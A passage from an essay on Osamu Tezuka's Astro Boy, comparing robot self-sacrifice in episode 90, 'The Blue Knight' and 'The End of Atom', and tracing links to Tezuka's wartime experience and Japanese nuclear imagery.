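In episode 90, "The Robot Fortress", which Tezuka also wrote and directed, humans accuse a group of robots of abducting a child. The robots hide inside a dam, which the humans besiege with soldiers and war machines. Atom fights on the robots' side, then discovers that the missing child has disguised himself as a robot. When Atom tries to take him back to his parents, the boy falls into the dam's pipes, and Atom saves him with the help of other robots. According to Animetudes, the rescue proves the robots' goodwill and ends the conflict.

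The robots seem to have done nothing to the boy. Finding him in his disguise should have cleared them, but peace comes only after they have saved his life. Similarly, in the first episode, Atom is released after the rescue at the circus.

The finale repeats the rescue on a much larger scale, but apparently without the accusation. None of the descriptions mentions humans threatening robots or asking them to prove anything. If Atom really is President of Earth by then, people had accepted him before he saved them, whereas in episode 90 the rescue came first. He also gains nothing from the rescue, while the robots at the dam live to enjoy the peace.

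A willingness to save people is a bad basis for robots' rights, but a viewer who had seen both episodes could easily conclude that it is why robots deserve equality. Humans in the series don't have to rescue anyone before others will leave them alone. If robots did, one who was too weak or unwilling to help would have no protection. The encyclopedia article *Astro Boy (1963 TV series)* describes the law in the first episode as letting robots lead the same lives as humans. A robot with that right could have stayed on Earth during the finale without losing it.

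### "The Blue Knight"

Tezuka had already written a much angrier story about how humans treat robots, "The Blue Knight", which ran in *Shōnen* from October 1965 to March 1966. *Volume 19*, on the fan site Astro Boy Online, summarises it in detail.

The knight is a robot called Blue Bon, whom Dr Los built along with a sister, Maria, and a little brother, Tonto. Count Burg marries Maria, the first robot to become a human's bride. But he hates robots, and he beats her for objecting when he whips his robot servants. When Tonto tries to rescue her, the count smashes both to pieces and dumps them on Los's doorstep. Blue Bon destroys the count's castle and begins attacking the mines where robots work and the factories that scrap old ones. He wants to abolish robot law and found a nation where robots are free.

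In his grief, Los had also altered Blue Bon, without telling him, so that he sometimes turned into Tonto or Maria. Robot law forbids robots to take on another identity without permission, so a human had made Blue Bon into something illegal.

Atom opposes the knight at first because the knight kills innocent people. Then the count finds that some robots can hold the knight's sword without getting a shock, and he persuades the police that these robots must be dangerous too. The police test every robot and send those who feel no shock to the scrapyard. Atom, Uran and Cobalt pass the test, but their parents fail. Atom takes his parents from the police, and the whole family joins the rebels in the mountains. He still doesn't want to hurt humans needlessly, but he now supports a robot nation.

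This story is better evidence of Atom's freedom than anything known about the finale. He defies the police and fights an army, so he is clearly capable of putting robots first. When the robots win and the knight wants to execute the captured soldiers, Atom turns against him as well. Los then arrives and is about to reveal the knight's past. The knight throws his spear at Los, and Atom gets in the way and dies.

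In some summaries, Atom dies for the count, but Astro Boy Online and Tanaka both say he dies for Los. This matters because Los had loved the robots he built, even though he later treated Blue Bon badly. Atom is protecting a particular person, and nobody has ordered him to.

Ochanomizu tells the knight that some robots are prepared to lay down their lives for humans, as Atom has just done. Ashamed, the knight takes off his armour to show how he changes shape, and apologises for what he did to Atom. The count then breaks free, grabs the knight's spear and stabs him in the back. Tezuka has a human kill the robot who learned from Atom's sacrifice and let down his guard, which suggests he wanted readers to do more than admire that sacrifice.

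The humans behave no better in the next story, from March to May 1966. Tenma will repair Atom only if he can have him back as his son, and he later demands that the ministry scrap Atom's robot family. Atom's parents tearfully volunteer, and Ochanomizu unhappily gives in and lets Tenma take Atom. So even Ochanomizu, the robots' best friend, is willing under pressure to let two of them die for a third. When Atom wakes up, he refuses to call Tenma his father, which breaks another article of robot law, and goes to free his family from the ministry's warehouse.

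Tanaka is wrong that "The Blue Knight" is the last episode of the series and that nobody can repair Atom afterwards. His remarks on Atom's "ultimate self-sacrifice" are about that story, not the flight to the sun.

### "The End of Atom"

Tezuka went further in "The End of Atom", from July 1970. According to the usual plot summary, robots rule the Earth and raise humans to fight each other to the death for entertainment. A young man escapes and wakes Atom, who has been standing in a museum. Atom fights the robots that chase them and is blown up, and robots still rule the world at the end.

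The robots treat humans as Hamegg treated robots in his circus, so they are no kinder than he was. Atom again dies for a human, but this time he doesn't save the world.

Tezuka wrote this three and a half years after the finale, and he may have changed his mind by then. "The Blue Knight" is more useful for judging what he thought in 1966, because he finished it nine months before the broadcast. Together, the stories suggest that he admired Atom for being willing to die for others, but didn't expect such a death to make either humans or robots treat the other better.

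### The war and the suicide pilots

Tezuka was 16 when the Second World War ended. Tanaka describes how Tezuka had to work at an army arsenal in Osaka, where his superiors punished him for drawing comics by sending him up a watchtower to look out for American bombers. During one raid, a bomb hit the roof two metres below him. He later heard that it had killed everyone in the shelter underneath. He walked to the river and saw bodies so badly broken that they no longer looked human.

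Tanaka traces Tezuka's hatred of war, and his distrust of politicians and military leaders, to this experience. In an essay that his translator Frederik Schodt excerpts in *The Astro Boy Essays* (2007), Tezuka admitted to changing his style to suit popular taste, but said he would never give up his opposition to war.

Atom, flying to his death with a device to deliver, resembles the Japanese suicide pilots of 1944 and 1945. Many parents watching on New Year's Eve would have remembered them, and Tezuka would have known the imagery from childhood. Tanaka writes about both the war and Atom's self-sacrifice but doesn't make this comparison. Sun Minqiao's thesis has a section on wartime children's comics in which boys become weapons, but it ends with Atom's first appearance in 1951, so it doesn't cover the finale.

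The comparison is limited because the pilots were attacking an enemy under military command, while Atom attacks nobody and saves people of every country. But the finale presents a child's death for others as heroic, as wartime propaganda had done. Tezuka is unlikely to have meant it as praise for the pilots. He may not have noticed the resemblance, or he may have wanted to give that kind of courage a better cause.

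The critic Eiji Ōtsuka connects Atom with the aftermath of the war. According to *The Astro Boy Problem and Immaturity* (2021), a blog essay on Ōtsuka's 2003 book about Atom, his argument starts from Tezuka's drawing style. Disney's characters could be flattened in one frame and recover in the next. Tezuka borrowed their cute, artificial bodies for his own characters, but gave those characters human hearts and let them die. Atom can therefore suffer and die like a person, but he can't grow up.

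Ōtsuka thinks this also describes Japan under the American occupation, when General MacArthur compared the country to a boy of twelve. In Atom's first story, from 1951, he offers his head to start peace talks between humans and aliens. After they make peace, the aliens send him an adult face and say they hope to meet again as adults.

The finale fits this idea, since Atom dies as a child and never becomes the adult the aliens hoped to meet, but the idea wouldn't do much to explain the ending, because Atom would have stayed a child even if he had come home. Neither the blog essay nor Sun Minqiao, who quotes the same argument, connects it with the finale.

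### A nuclear-powered boy and the sun

Atom's name suggests a link to nuclear power, but it is less clear how literal that link is. Tanaka says that Tezuka never adopted the idea of a small reactor inside Atom's body. Akihiro Yamamoto, citing the critic Minato Kawamura, reports that Atom had a "super-small nuclear engine" in the April 1956 issue of *Shōnen*. Yamamoto is probably right, since he identifies a particular issue.

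Yamamoto shows that the 1950s manga often depicted nuclear energy as frightening. In a 1953 story, a repair makes Atom so powerful that he glows and sets fire to whatever he holds. Ochanomizu compares his body to an atomic bomb and warns that anyone who touches him will die of radiation. In a 1956 story, a plan to use nuclear energy to clear the Japanese Alps for farmland makes Mount Fuji erupt.

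Supporters of nuclear power used the sun as a symbol. In early 1954, the newspaper *Yomiuri Shinbun* ran 31 articles on the peaceful use of nuclear energy under the title "The Sun is Finally Captured". Because the sun runs on nuclear reactions, the finale can be read as a warning that nuclear power gets out of control and a boy called Atom has to die to contain it.

Yamamoto, by contrast, finds that the dark side of nuclear energy gradually disappeared from *Atom* from the 1960s onwards, as the animated series made its hero a friend to Japanese children. His chapter is about the 1950s manga and doesn't discuss the finale, but the finale seems to fit the trend. In descriptions of the episode, the disaster is caused by a problem with the sun, not by a bomb or reactor. A nuclear-powered robot fixes the problem with a machine, which is closer to the newspaper's optimism than to the stories about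 radiation.
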